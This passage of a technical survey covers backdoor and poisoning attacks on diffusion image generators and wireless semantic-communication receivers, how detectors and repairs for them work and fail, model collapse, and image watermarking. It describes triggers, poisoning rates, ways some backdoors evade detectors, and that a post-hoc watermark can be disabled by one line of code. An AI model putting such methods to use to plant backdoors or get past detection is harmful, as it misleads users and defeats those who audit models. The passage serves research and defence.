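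Most of the attacks that take captions were less successful on Stable Diffusion 2.0. BadT2I's success rate for replacing an object fell from 40.3% to 8.3%, and that of the personalisation attack that retrains the generator fell from 51.3% to 4.4%. EvilEdit's rate fell less, to 52.6%, and the rates for attacks on style hardly changed. Both versions of Stable Diffusion are old, so these rates are a poor guide to how well the attacks would work on a current model.

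### Poisoning without a trigger

Some attackers want every user of a model to see the effect. In *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), Jang, Choi and colleagues blended a company's logo into training images so that it looked like a natural part of the scene. Models trained on these images added the logo to new pictures even though no prompt mentioned it. The method relies on diffusion models' tendency to reproduce any pattern that appears often enough in their training data.

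This attack needs access only to the training data, and the poisoned images can spread as an attractive free dataset. Defences that search for triggers won't detect it because it has no trigger. But its effect is easier to notice than that of a backdoor, which can stay hidden until somebody uses its trigger. Anyone who generates a few hundred test images and runs a logo detector on them has a good chance of noticing a logo that keeps appearing.

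Artists can use poisoning against companies that train on their work without permission. Nightshade, a tool that Shan, Ding and colleagues described in 2024, alters an image so slightly that people can hardly see the change. A model that trains on the altered image learns the wrong association. For example, it may learn from a picture of a dog to associate the word "dog" with cats. Fewer than 100 such images could corrupt one prompt in SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, and the damage spread to related concepts.

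That number is far smaller than the thousands of images BadDiffusion needed because the two attacks have different aims. Nightshade only has to outweigh the pictures of one concept, and even a huge training set contains relatively few of those. A poisoning rate calculated over the whole dataset can therefore make a serious attack look negligible. Shan and colleagues propose the tool as a last resort for artists when companies ignore their requests to be left out of training data, but a vandal could use the same technique to damage a model that was trained with permission.

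### Working out the trigger from the model

A defender who suspects a downloaded model can try to reconstruct the trigger. PureDiffusion, the method of Truong and Le, starts with a random pattern d, adds it to the noise, and changes it step by step to reduce

‖ê(x_t, t) − λ_t · d‖²

where x_t is what the sampler has made of the noise and the pattern by step t. A backdoored network reports the proportion λ_t of its trigger as noise, so the true trigger gives a low value. An earlier method, Elijah, uses the same idea only for the first denoising step and assumes a proportion of 0.5, which fits the formula for BadDiffusion. Another, TERD, looks for a pattern that makes the network respond in the same way to different noise. PureDiffusion follows the signal over as many as 50 steps and then refines the pattern with a comparison of this second kind.

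The defender still has to decide whether the recovered pattern indicates a backdoor. PureDiffusion generates several images with the pattern and several without it. If the images with the pattern are at least five times as similar to one another as the images without it, the model probably has a backdoor. A second test checks whether the pattern differs from what the same search finds in clean models.

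Truong and Le tried the three methods on 100 clean models and 200 backdoored ones, using small images. The simple triggers were those the attacks normally use, such as a grey box. The difficult ones included a large stop sign and warning signs. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method caught.

| Attack | Elijah, simple | Elijah, difficult | TERD, simple | TERD, difficult | PureDiffusion, simple | PureDiffusion, difficult |
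|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 89.1% | 25.0% | 96.2% | 11.7% | 100% | 92.6% |
| TrojDiff | 43.2% | 15.9% | 92.5% | 65.5% | 100% | 98.3% |
| VillanDiffusion | 11.5% | 8.2% | 88.9% | 5.8% | 100% | 76.2% |

Elijah also wrongly flagged more than half of the clean models in one of these tests, while PureDiffusion never flagged more than about 4%. The older methods evidently depended on triggers that were easy to find, so an attacker could defeat them just by choosing a different picture.

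PureDiffusion similarly depends on an assumption about the type of attack, because λ_t follows a different formula for each one. Even a defender who has the whole model must guess which family of attack to look for. A defender who can't see the noise schedule has to plant a backdoor in a copy of the model and measure λ_t there, which a seller who offers the model only as a service may not allow.

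The two tests for the recovered pattern have different weaknesses, so Truong and Le use both. When a backdoor had three possible targets, the images with the trigger were less alike, and comparing images caught only 52.5% of the models. When the trigger looked like ordinary noise, examining the pattern caught only 23.7%. Together, the tests caught about 97% or more in both settings. The search can also help attackers, because in nearly half of the cases the recovered trigger set off the backdoor more reliably than the original one.

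### A trigger hidden in a photograph

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Parasite*, attack models that turn one picture into another. They hide the target picture inside the input photograph by making small changes to its frequencies, which people can hardly see. During training, the network learns to give the noise estimate that makes the sampler's formula return the hidden picture instead of the visible one:

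ê = (x_t − √a_t · y) / √(1 − a_t)

The attacker can then hide a new picture of the same type, such as a different written character, and the model will produce it. The attack succeeded at least 97.6% of the time on two versions of Stable Diffusion, and the models' ordinary images were as good as before. The defenses Elijah and TERD detected none of the backdoors.

These detectors had a detection rate of zero against Parasite because they search for one fixed pattern that shifts the starting noise, and Parasite has no such pattern. The result doesn't rule out that other detectors could catch this kind of attack. Clipping the estimate of the clean image would probably not help, because in this attack the estimate is a normal picture.

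### Watching the noise estimates

Wang and colleagues look for signs of a backdoor while the model is running. From one denoising step to the next, the network's noise estimate normally changes smoothly. When a trigger pulls the image towards the attacker's target, the estimate tends to jump at certain steps. For a prompt c, they measure

change at step t = average of (ê_t(c) − ê_(t−1)(c))²

They first record this change for 500 clean prompts and compute its mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t at each step. A new prompt raises an alarm if its change exceeds μ_t + k_t · σ_t at any step they check. For example, if the mean is 0.010, the standard deviation 0.002 and k_t is 3, the limit is 0.016. The multiplier k_t ranges from 2.5, at steps where clean prompts vary most, to 6, where they vary least. Using a single low k_t for all steps would cause too many false alarms.

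In the main test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, half of the prompts contained a trigger, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The method was right 96.2% of the time for VillanDiffusion and more than 91% for two versions of BadT2I, but only about 75% for EvilEdit and a personalisation backdoor. Its average was 86.1%, compared with 75.1% for the best older method. On SDXL, the average over four attacks fell to 78.5%. Stable Diffusion 3 uses flow matching, so the method compared successive states of the image instead of noise estimates. It reached 81.1%, though only against BadT2I.

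These figures measure something different from those for PureDiffusion. Trigger recovery can check a model before anybody uses it, whereas this method can raise an alarm only when somebody enters the trigger, which may happen very rarely in a real service. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean prompts, there would be about 500 false alarms for every real trigger.

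The method also relies on the honesty of the company that runs the model. Wang and colleagues imagine an outside auditor who never sees the weights but receives a log of the noise estimates. They assume the company downloaded a bad model by mistake and wants to cooperate, but a dishonest company could supply false logs. They suggest secure hardware to protect the logs from the auditor, but did not build it.

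They tested several ways to evade the detector. One was to add a training penalty that keeps successive noise estimates close together. This made the backdoor harder to detect, but it also made the model's images much worse, with and without the trigger, so a user might reject the model. They also trained BadT2I to act only in the last denoising steps, which the detector does not check, but the attack never succeeded. By then the sampler has presumably settled most of the image, so it is too late to insert something new.

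Changing how closely images follow the prompt is much simpler, but it weakened detection more. Users can adjust this setting, which affects the size of the noise estimates, so detection became much worse when the new prompts used a different setting from the 500 clean ones. The company can avoid this by keeping separate records for each setting.

### Can the backdoor be removed?

Removing a backdoor is harder than blocking one prompt, because the repair may damage the rest of the model. Lin and colleagues tested T2IShield, which locates the trigger words and edits the model so that they mean nothing. The success rate of every object-replacement attack fell to zero, but according to the published figures, so did the models' accuracy on ordinary prompts. Either the repair ruined the models or the evaluation was faulty.

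Another defence replaces words in the prompt with synonyms and leaves the model untouched. For the personalisation backdoor that learns a new word, this reduced the success rate from 88.7% to 40%. RickRolling still succeeded every time, and BadT2I's success rate rose from 40.3% to 83.3%. Those two attacks used a look-alike letter and an invisible character, respectively, as triggers, and replacing a nearby word with a synonym doesn't remove either.

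Wang and colleagues repair the model without finding the trigger. They take one prompt that raised an alarm, use a language model to write 100 longer prompts that contain it unchanged, and generate pictures from these with a clean diffusion model. They then retrain the suspect model to follow the clean pictures and move away from its own bad ones, but only at the denoising steps where the alarm occurred. The repair took about three minutes and reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 84.9% to 1.5%. Retraining at all steps for the same length of time left the success rate at 29.7%. The quality of ordinary images stayed about the same on average but fell somewhat for both versions of BadT2I.

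The repair requires another model that draws the suspicious prompt correctly, which may be hard to find for a specialised model. It also requires someone to have already noticed the suspicious prompt. If the attacker planted a second backdoor with a different trigger, it would go unnoticed until someone used that trigger.

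## What happens when a radio system learns from poisoned or generated data?

Radio systems can pick up backdoors much as image generators do, because their developers also rely on other people's data and models. Radio systems can also fail without an attacker if they are trained on generated data that looks realistic but doesn't match how radio waves behave.

### Where outside data gets in

Recording their own measurements is expensive, so developers look for data elsewhere. One source is crowdsourcing, in which customers' phones report signal strength or channel measurements as people move around. The operator gets readings from places it could never afford to survey, but anybody with a phone can send false ones.

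In federated learning, many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data and send only the changes to a server, which averages them. The recordings stay on the device, so the server can't inspect them for poison. However, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction*, expect the averaging to dilute a backdoor planted by a single participant, and later rounds of training may erase it. With a hundred equal participants, one bad update has a hundredth of the weight. An attacker could compensate by sending a much larger update, unless the server limits the size of updates.

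A third source of risk is a model that someone else has trained. Many teams download diffusion models because training them takes so long. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) notes that training one early model on pictures of bedrooms took more than two weeks on eight graphics cards. It also cites the discovery of over 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models.

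Developers can fill gaps in their training data with synthetic channel data from a simulator or a generative model. They depend on whoever built the generator and on the data it learned from.

### A trigger in the channel

Wan and colleagues attack semantic communication systems that send pictures. The attacker controls the training and adds a second task to it. For a small share p of the examples, the simulated channel has unusual conditions, and the "correct" output is a picture of the attacker's choice:

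loss = (1 − p) · (error against the picture sent, normal channel) + p · (error against the attacker's picture, trigger channel)

The trigger can be a certain level of noise or a certain kind of fading, so nobody has to alter the picture being sent. The attacker may not need to be present, because driving from open country into a city can change the fading enough to set off the backdoor.

In one test on small photographs, the trigger was noise ten times as strong as the signal. With 1% of the examples poisoned, in 99.9% to 100% of cases a classifier recognised the rebuilt picture as the attacker's. In normal conditions, the classifier's accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of its accuracy with a clean system. But an ordinary system would probably produce a very poor picture at that noise level, so a clear one should look suspicious. A receiver could also refuse to decode such a weak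 signal.

Fading is a more worrying trigger because it is common. The backdoor succeeded more than 99% of the time with three kinds of fading, but it reduced the quality of normal pictures by 3.4 to 5.9 decibels, which means the typical pixel error rose from about 0.7% of the brightness range to between 1.0% and 1.4%. Few people would see the difference, and an operator could measure it only by comparing the system with a clean version.

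The backdoor built by Wan and colleagues always produced the same fixed picture, whatever the sender transmitted. It did not hide tumours in medical scans or remove obstacles from a vehicle's view, which are the dangers they warn of. They also trained the normal task on a channel without fading, so in a city where fading is routine, the same wrong picture would keep appearing and users would soon complain.

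Wan and colleagues test for the backdoor by feeding the receiver's network pure noise of gradually increasing strength. A clean network produces nothing recognisable, while the backdoored one eventually produces the attacker's picture. The test doesn't repair the network, and they expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade it. It may also miss backdoors with fading triggers, since one of these stayed dormant at every noise level they tried.

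### A trigger sent over the air

In *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) consider a receiver that serves two senders whose signals overlap in the air. Separate networks at the receiver rebuild and label each sender's pictures. During training, the attacker transmits a weak, fixed waveform, and the receiver learns to give the second sender's pictures a false label whenever that waveform is present. After training, the attacker can trigger the false label by transmitting the waveform again.

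The first sender's labels are hardly affected, and the rebuilt pictures from both senders still look right. A person could therefore see the correct picture while a machine acts on the wrong label.

Sagduyu and colleagues simulated this with the same set of small photographs. They report a high success rate over a broad range of trigger strengths and poisoning rates, while accuracy without the trigger fell by only 0.07% on average. However, the trigger has to arrive at the same point in the signal as it did during training, or the success rate drops almost to the level of guessing. Training with ten different arrival times made the attack more tolerant of timing errors. When the trigger had a tenth of the signal's power and the poisoning rate was 10%, the attack then kept 91.5% of the success rate achieved with perfect timing.

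The attack requires access to the training process as well as a transmitter, because someone has to change the labels of the poisoned examples for only one of the two senders.

As a defence, Sagduyu and colleagues trained the receiver on signals containing other random waveforms, but with the correct labels. The attack's success rate fell close to that of guessing, and accuracy on ordinary signals rose slightly. The defender had to know what kind of trigger to expect, but not the attacker's waveform.

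### A trigger from an overdriven amplifier

Some receivers use a neural network to recognise a signal's modulation scheme, the way the transmitter represents bits as changes in the wave. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, plant a backdoor in such a network through a flaw in power amplifiers, which cut off the peaks of a signal that is too strong. The attacker strengthens parts of some training signals so that the amplifier distorts them, and gives these signals a false label. To use the backdoor, the attacker estimates the distortion and transmits it on top of somebody else's signal.

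In simulation, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time when 5% of the training signals were poisoned and the signal was six times as strong as the noise. Two earlier attacks had to poison 12% and 15% of the signals to do as well. The network's accuracy on normal signals stayed within about 2% of that of a network trained on clean data.

Three standard defences failed, and Salmi and Bogucka give a different reason for each. The first searches for a small added pattern that pushes every input towards the same answer, but this trigger cuts off the signal's peaks, which doesn't work like adding a pattern. The second disturbs the input and checks whether the answer is suspiciously stable. They suggest it failed because the trigger changes the signal's amplitude but not its underlying structure. The third looks for a separate cluster of poisoned examples inside the network, and it found none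 because the trigger behaves like natural distortion.

The attacker still needs a way to get false labels into the dataset, so the paper's claim that the attack can poison it without breaking into the computer that stores it is only partly true. An outsider who contributes labelled recordings to a shared collection could add false labels, but one who only transmits near the victim's antenna could not. The simulation also aligns the trigger perfectly with the victim's signal, and the results of Sagduyu and colleagues suggest that timing could matter a great deal.

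| Attack | Victim | Poisoning rate | Success | Effect on normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Image sender and receiver | 1% | 99.9–100% | Accuracy within 0.4 points; fading triggers also cost 3.4–5.9 dB of image quality |
| Sagduyu and colleagues | Receiver for two image senders | Several, including 10% | High, but near guessing if mistimed | Accuracy 0.07% lower on average |
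| Salmi and Bogucka | Modulation classifier | 5% | About 95% | Accuracy within about 2% |

None of these attacks targeted a diffusion model, and none of the signals were transmitted. A diffusion model that reconstructs images from radio signals also learns from pairs of signals and images, so false pairs could presumably corrupt it too.

Other defences for semantic communication look for triggers in the data being sent. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks via Similarity in Semantic Communication Systems* (2025) proposes flagging training samples whose meaning is too far from that of clean data. *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning* (2026) proposes "semantic smoothing", which needs no retraining and has a mathematical guarantee as long as the picture with the trigger is close to the clean one. Neither approach seems suited to a trigger in the channel,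 because the picture being sent is then completely normal.

### Diffusion as a protective filter

A diffusion model can also protect a receiver. In a method called purification, the defender adds noise to a picture to mask an attacker's small changes, then uses the model to remove the noise. The defender has to add enough noise to stop the attack without destroying the picture.

Ren, Wu and colleagues (2023) present a system called DiffuSeC in *Asymmetric Diffusion Based Channel-Adaptive Secure Wireless Semantic Communications*. The sender adds noise before transmitting, and the receiver removes it. The channel also adds noise, so the receiver can take more steps to remove noise than the sender took to add it. A reinforcement learning program chooses both numbers of steps to suit the channel.

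The simulation used small photographs and a classifier that was right 95.3% of the time on clean pictures. An attack on the pictures reduced its accuracy to zero. With DiffuSeC, accuracy under attack rose to as much as 88.0%. Without an attack, accuracy with DiffuSeC was at most 91.1%, so the filter lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about four percentage points. On the noisiest channel, its accuracy under attack fell to 73.9%, compared with 80.8% for an older system trained on attacked examples.

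The attack in this test seems to have targeted only the classifier, but an attacker who knows about the filter can plan for it. *DiffAttack* (2023) describes an attack designed for diffusion-based purification. Earlier methods had struggled to beat this kind of filter because it is random and has many steps to calculate through.

*SecDiff* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses diffusion to defend against two attacks on the radio link. The first is jamming, in which the attacker transmits noise on some of the frequencies. SecDiff looks for frequencies with unusual power, discards the signal received on them, and uses a diffusion model to fill in the missing parts of the transmitted image. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 300 photographs of faces over a simulated channel with a fifth of the frequencies jammed. The peak signal-to-noise ratio was 26.77 decibels, compared with 25.09 for the same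 system without diffusion, so the squared pixel error fell by about a third. Fréchet inception distance improved far more, from 155 to 42. The diffusion model evidently made the faces much more realistic but only somewhat more accurate, and some of the added detail may be invented.

The second attack is pilot spoofing, in which the attacker sends false pilot signals so that the receiver measures the channel wrongly and misreads everything that follows. SecDiff alternates between estimating the picture and correcting its estimate of the channel. It recovered a usable picture 74% of the time, compared with 37.3% for an older diffusion method and never for the system without diffusion. But the method is sensitive to its settings, and it succeeded only 3% of the time with three rounds of correction instead of five. Each picture took about six seconds, which is too slow for live video.

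A diffusion model alone may not be able to remove very strong jamming. *Towards Secure Semantic Transmission In the Era of GenAI* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing most of it with conventional methods first, then using diffusion for the rest.

### A backdoor in the filter

Zhao and colleagues used a diffusion model trained by someone else, as many developers would. Li and colleagues show the risk of doing this with DIFF2, an attack that corrupts a diffusion model used to purify images. The corrupted model removes ordinary attacks but lets through one designed by the attacker.

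The trigger is a faint pattern spread across the whole picture. The attacker designs it to fool image classifiers, using a substitute classifier because the real one is unknown. A clean filter would normally remove the pattern, so the attacker trains the filter on pictures that contain it. The filter then learns to treat the pattern as part of a normal picture and restores it. The added noise doesn't fully hide the pattern, because small shifts in thousands of colour values add up, as they do with BadDiffusion's trigger.

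Unlike BadDiffusion, which needs a special loss, DIFF2 can work by poisoning data alone, because the model only has to return the trigger picture unchanged, which ordinary training already teaches. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model on small photographs, some of which contained the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the classifier gave any wrong answer.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
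|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 41.5% | 89.0% |
| 1% | 74.9% | 88.7% |
| 2% | 79.1% | 88.9% |

With a clean filter, the classifier got 11.6% of the trigger pictures wrong and 89.2% of ordinary pictures right. If the victim fine-tunes on 50,000 photographs, 0.3% of them is only 150.

The attack's success depends on how closely the substitute classifier resembles the real one. When the attacker supplied the whole filter, the success rate was at least about 78% against three classifiers of similar design. It was 35.4% against a vision transformer, which has a very different design. Adding a transformer to the substitutes raised this to 57.3%.

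Training the classifier on attacked examples reduced the attack's success rate to 22–28%, but an attacker who prepared for this defence raised it again to 50–62%. Li and colleagues argue that Elijah, the trigger-recovery method, would not find DIFF2 because the trigger is in the input picture, not the starting noise.

The paper also proposes a test for backdoored filters. The defender adds noise to clean pictures until almost nothing is left, lets the filter rebuild them, and passes the results to the classifier. A backdoored filter tends to insert its trigger, so the classifier's answers bunch together in the class that the attacker chose. The test separated ten clean filters from ten backdoored ones fairly well when the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer, but results for the two groups overlapped when any wrong answer would do.

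*SemPurify* (2026) describes a method that removes triggers from pictures while preserving their meaning. It performed well against several types of trigger, whereas an older method, which cleans only the pictures it flags as suspicious, let through the poisoned ones it missed. These methods protect a classifier that has a backdoor, which is a different problem from a corrupted filter.

Li and colleagues tested DIFF2 only on images. A filter for radio signals would face the same risk in principle, but the trigger would have to pass through the transmitter and the channel to reach the filter, and a faint pattern might not arrive intact.

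### Channels that can't exist

Generated data can do damage even without an attacker. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term "wireless hallucination" in *Wireless Hallucination in Generative AI-enabled Communications* for output that seems reasonable but is wrong or unusable under real physical or technical conditions. For example, a model might allocate 25 megahertz of spectrum when only 20 are available, invent a kind of fading unknown to engineers, or use rural settings to simulate a city, which would make signals travel too far and produce too few echoes.

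Some of these errors are easy to catch. Radio waves take 100 nanoseconds to travel 30 metres, so a generated channel between two devices 30 metres apart can't have a signal that arrives in 50 nanoseconds. A rural channel labelled as urban is harder to detect, because it is physically possible and would be correct for a rural area.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to training data that covers too few situations, the randomness of generative models, unclear goals, and a lack of checks on the output. To reduce it in a diffusion model that estimates channels, they added GAN-generated data for under-represented conditions, changed the network to give more weight to the relevant parts of its input, and used a language model to choose between specialised versions. The normalised error, which is the power of the error divided by the power of the true channel, fell by 0.19.

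But a lower average error doesn't necessarily mean fewer impossible channels. A model that is slightly wrong everywhere can get the same score as one that is nearly always right but occasionally absurd. Counting how many outputs violate a known limit would measure hallucination more directly. Fan and colleagues similarly warn that realism scores may not show how useful generated data is for a radio task.

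### Learning from its own output

The errors can grow if generated data goes back into training. An operator might train a generator on real measurements, add its output to a shared collection, and train next year's generator on the mixture. After a few rounds, nobody may know which recordings are real. When repeated training on generated data reduces the quality or variety of the output, researchers call it model collapse.

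A simple calculation shows why variety shrinks. Suppose a generator learns only the mean and variance of a single number, and each new version fits a normal distribution to 100 samples from the previous one. Samples vary slightly less around their own average than around the true one, so the usual formula, which divides by the sample size, lowers the variance by an average of 1% per round. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is about 37% of the original.

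Rare conditions can disappear much sooner. If 1% of channels come from a lift shaft or a tunnel, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. A generator trained on a sample with none can't learn about them, and neither can later generators trained only on its output. Real generators use far more data, which slows this loss, but they also make errors that later versions may copy. Keeping the original measurements in every training round helps because they still contain the variety that the generated data has lost.

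### What real measurements can catch

The standard safeguard is to keep some real measurements out of training and test the model on them. The test can reveal that a model has become less accurate in general, or that a generator's channels have too few echoes or too little variety. It works only for conditions that the measurements cover. If a kind of channel occurs once in 1,000 measurements, there is a 61% chance that a test set of 500 contains no examples of it.

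Backdoors are harder to find this way because the attacker designs them to preserve normal performance. On 10,000 test pictures, a measured accuracy of 80% has a random error of about 0.4 percentage points, so a drop of 0.07 points would be undetectable. The operator could measure the 2% loss in the modulation attack, but only with a clean model for comparison.

Whether a test exposes a backdoor also depends on the trigger. Measurements from many different places would probably expose a backdoor that reacts to ordinary city fading, because the wrong picture would appear during the test. If the trigger is a random waveform that only the attacker knows, it would almost certainly be absent from those measurements.

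The held-out data also has to come from a trusted source. Suppose 5% of the examples in a crowdsourced dataset contain a trigger and a false label, and the developer sets aside a random tenth for testing. About 5% of the test data will also be poisoned. On those examples, the backdoored model's answers match the false test labels, so it may score higher than a clean model.

Generated recordings can get into the test set in the same way. If some of them came from the generator being tested, or from one trained on similar data, the tested generator's output will seem more realistic than it is. Developers can avoid this by recording the test data themselves or by finding a reliable way to tell generated recordings from real ones.

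## How is a watermark put into generated data and detected?

Operators can separate generated recordings from real ones if whoever runs the generator marks its output. Researchers have developed and tested most watermarks for generated data on images, but some methods place the mark in the random noise that any diffusion model starts from.

### What a watermark has to do

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the system Google uses to watermark the images its models generate. People should not notice the mark. The detector should find it after ordinary processing such as compression or cropping, and should hardly ever flag unmarked data. The mark often also has to carry a message, such as which model or customer produced the image, and it should resist deliberate attempts to remove or forge it.

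A stronger watermark survives more edits but is easier to see. A longer message leaves less of the signal for each bit, so an edit destroys more of the message. Lowering the detector's threshold catches more damaged marks but also flags more unmarked files.

*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes robustness from security. A mark that survives every kind of compression is robust, but it is not secure if an attacker can copy it onto other images. The paper also distinguishes the message from the key, a secret that determines what the mark looks like and how to find it.

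### Adding the mark afterwards

A post-hoc watermark changes an image after the generator has finished it. Modern versions use two neural networks: an encoder f that adds a faint pattern to the image x, and a decoder g that looks for it. The developer trains them together and edits the images at random in between, so that they learn a pattern that survives editing. If τ is a random edit and d measures the visible difference between two images, training tries to minimise

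average of [loss(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(τ(x)), unmarked)], with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

The first term penalises the decoder for missing a marked image, and the second for flagging an unmarked one. The limit ε keeps the pattern faint. If the watermark has to carry a message, the encoder also receives a list of bits, which the decoder has to recover.

A post-hoc watermark works with any generator, but anyone who has the generator's code can leave the encoder out. The original open-source release of Stable Diffusion came with such a watermark, and users could switch it off by disabling a single line of code.

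### Building the mark into the image decoder

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, avoid this weakness by changing the generator itself. A latent diffusion model ends with an image decoder, a network that expands the compressed result into a full picture. Fernandez and colleagues first train a watermark encoder and a network that reads the mark, which they call the extractor. They discard the encoder, choose a signature of 48 bits, and retrain the image decoder until the extractor reads that signature in every picture it produces:

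loss = error in the extracted bits + λ · visible difference from the original decoder's picture

The retraining uses fewer than 500 images, takes about a minute on one graphics card and leaves the diffusion steps unchanged. A provider can also give each customer a copy of the model with a different signature, so that it can trace a picture to the customer who made it.

The extractor detected 99% of unedited marked pictures at a threshold that should wrongly flag one unmarked picture in a billion. It detected 84% after cropping to a tenth of the picture, and 65% after cropping, brightening and compression together. The marked pictures differed from the original model's by about 3% of the brightness range at a typical pixel. The image decoder had learned to put most of the change in textured areas, where people are less likely to see it. Pictures with large uniform areas were harder to mark.

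### A pattern in the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, a watermark pattern in the starting noise affects features such as the layout of the scene. It does not add a separate texture over the image that an edit could remove.

The detector compresses the picture with the model's own encoder and then recovers the noise by inversion, usually with an empty prompt because the user's prompt is unavailable. Inversion is inexact, so these methods spread the watermark over many values.

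Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced this approach in *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023). They draw the starting noise as usual and calculate its Fourier transform, which describes it as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. In a small disc containing the coarsest waves, they replace the values with a key made of concentric rings, each with a single value all the way round. They then reverse the transform and generate the picture. Rotating a picture also rotates its Fourier transform, and concentric rings look the same after a rotation.

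To check a picture, the detector recovers the noise, transforms it and measures how far the disc is from the key:

η = (1/σ²) · sum of |k_i − y_i|²

Here k_i are the values of the key, y_i are the recovered values, and σ² is the average squared size of the recovered values. For an unmarked picture, the recovered values should look like normally distributed noise. This assumption gives the probability that an unmarked picture would have an η this small by chance.

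The detector found nearly every marked picture that had not been edited. It ranked a marked picture above an unmarked one 97.5% of the time, averaged over unedited pictures and six strong edits. But with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked pictures, it found only 69% of the marked ones.

The watermark may also resist rotation less reliably than its design suggests. In the original test, the detector ranked rotated pictures correctly 93.5% of the time. *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) reports a reproduction that closely matched the original results on unedited and blurred pictures but reached only 46.3% on rotated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the model version or the sampler did not help. In theory, rotation leaves the rings unchanged, but the detector can recover them only by inversion, and inverting a rotated picture may not produce rotated noise.

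Tree-Ring also carries no message. An operator could give each user a different key, but *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) notes that the detector has difficulty distinguishing between keys, so only a few are usable.

### Choosing the noise with a key

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Shading*, put a message of 256 bits into the noise. Stable Diffusion starts from 16,384 random numbers, which leaves room for 64 copies of each bit. The method encrypts the copies with a secret key, so they look like random coin flips, and uses each encrypted bit to choose the sign of one number. A 0 gives a negative number and a 1 a positive one:

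z = Q((u + bit) / 2)

Here u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and Q converts a probability into the corresponding point of the normal distribution. If u = 0.5, a 0 bit gives Q(0.25), about −0.67, and a 1 bit gives Q(0.75), about 0.67. Because the encrypted bits are half zeros and half ones, the resulting numbers follow the same normal distribution as ordinary starting noise.

The detector recovers the noise by inversion, keeps only the signs, decrypts them, and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit. If the recovered numbers have a correlation of only 0.5 with the true ones, a third of the signs will be wrong. But if those errors are independent, the vote will give the wrong value for only about 0.3% of the bits, or fewer than one of the 256 on average.

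Yang and colleagues showed the trade-off between capacity and robustness directly by testing messages of different lengths. The table gives the share of bits that the detector read correctly.

| Length of message | Copies of each bit | Unedited pictures | Average over nine strong edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 256 | 100% | 99.6% |
| 256 bits | 64 | 99.99% | 97.2% |
| 1,024 bits | 16 | 99.9% | 87.7% |
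| 4,096 bits | 4 | 94.1% | 73.0% |

With 256 bits and an expected false-positive rate of one in a million, the detector found over 99% of edited pictures, compared with about 90% for Tree-Ring and 50% for Stable Signature in the same test. Gowal and colleagues point out that the nine edits did not include rotations or flips. Changing the number of sampling steps, or how closely the picture followed its prompt, made almost no difference, so the operator does not need to record these settings.

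### How many matches are enough?

A detector for a mark of this kind compares the bits it reads with the bits it expects. An unmarked file still matches about half of them by chance. If every bit is an independent coin flip, a 256-bit mark gives

average = 256 / 2 = 128
standard deviation = √256 / 2 = 8

If the operator sets the limit at 168 matches, 5 standard deviations above the average, the probability that an unmarked file reaches it is about 3 in 10 million. A service that checks a billion unmarked files would raise about 300 false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, which many experiments use, it would raise 10 million.

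Even 300 false alarms may be too many if marked files are rare. If only 1,000 of the billion files carry the mark and the detector finds them all, nearly a quarter of its alarms will be false.

A limit of 168 matching bits out of 256 leaves a wide margin for damage. An edited picture with 97.2% of its bits intact matches about 249 bits, and one with a quarter of its bits wrong still matches 192. Shorter marks tolerate less error. For roughly the same false-positive rate, Stable Signature needs 41 of its 48 bits to match, or 85%, compared with 66% for a 256-bit mark.

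Tracing users requires a higher limit because the detector compares each file with every user's signature. With a million users and a limit of 168, about 28% of unmarked files would match at least one user's signature. Bringing the false-match rate for the whole search back to 3 in 10 million would require a limit of about 185. Fernandez and colleagues similarly raised their limit from 41 to 44 for a thousand users. With 100,000 users, they could identify the right one for 98% of unedited pictures but only 40% of heavily edited ones.

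All these probabilities depend on the coin-flip assumption. Fernandez and colleagues found that their extractor's bits for unmarked images were biased and correlated, so they added a step to correct this. Without a correction, false alarms can be far more common. If the 256 bits came in 64 groups of four that always agreed, the standard deviation would double to 16. An unmarked file would then reach 168 matches about 0.8% of the time, or about 8 million false alarms in a billion files instead of 300.

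Gowal and colleagues prefer to measure the false-positive rate on real data. They run the detector on n unmarked images and compare a new image's score with theirs:

p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

A small p means that unmarked images rarely score so high. Calculating p from unmarked images avoids the coin-flip assumption but takes a lot of data. With n unmarked images, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 3 in 10 million requires more than 3 million images. They also have to resemble the files that the detector will later test. The same method with marked images shows when a score is too low for a marked image, and the detector can return no verdict in unclear cases.

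### Undetectable without the key

Yang and colleagues proved that Gaussian Shading is "performance-lossless", meaning that no efficient test can distinguish a marked picture from an unmarked one. But Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, point out that the proof covers only single pictures. If the operator reuses a key and message, every picture starts from noise with the same signs, so a large set of pictures has more in common than unmarked pictures would. When Gunn and colleagues used one key to generate many pictures of a rose from the same prompt, the flower was always in the same place, and a standard measure of variety fell from 0.757 to 0.650.

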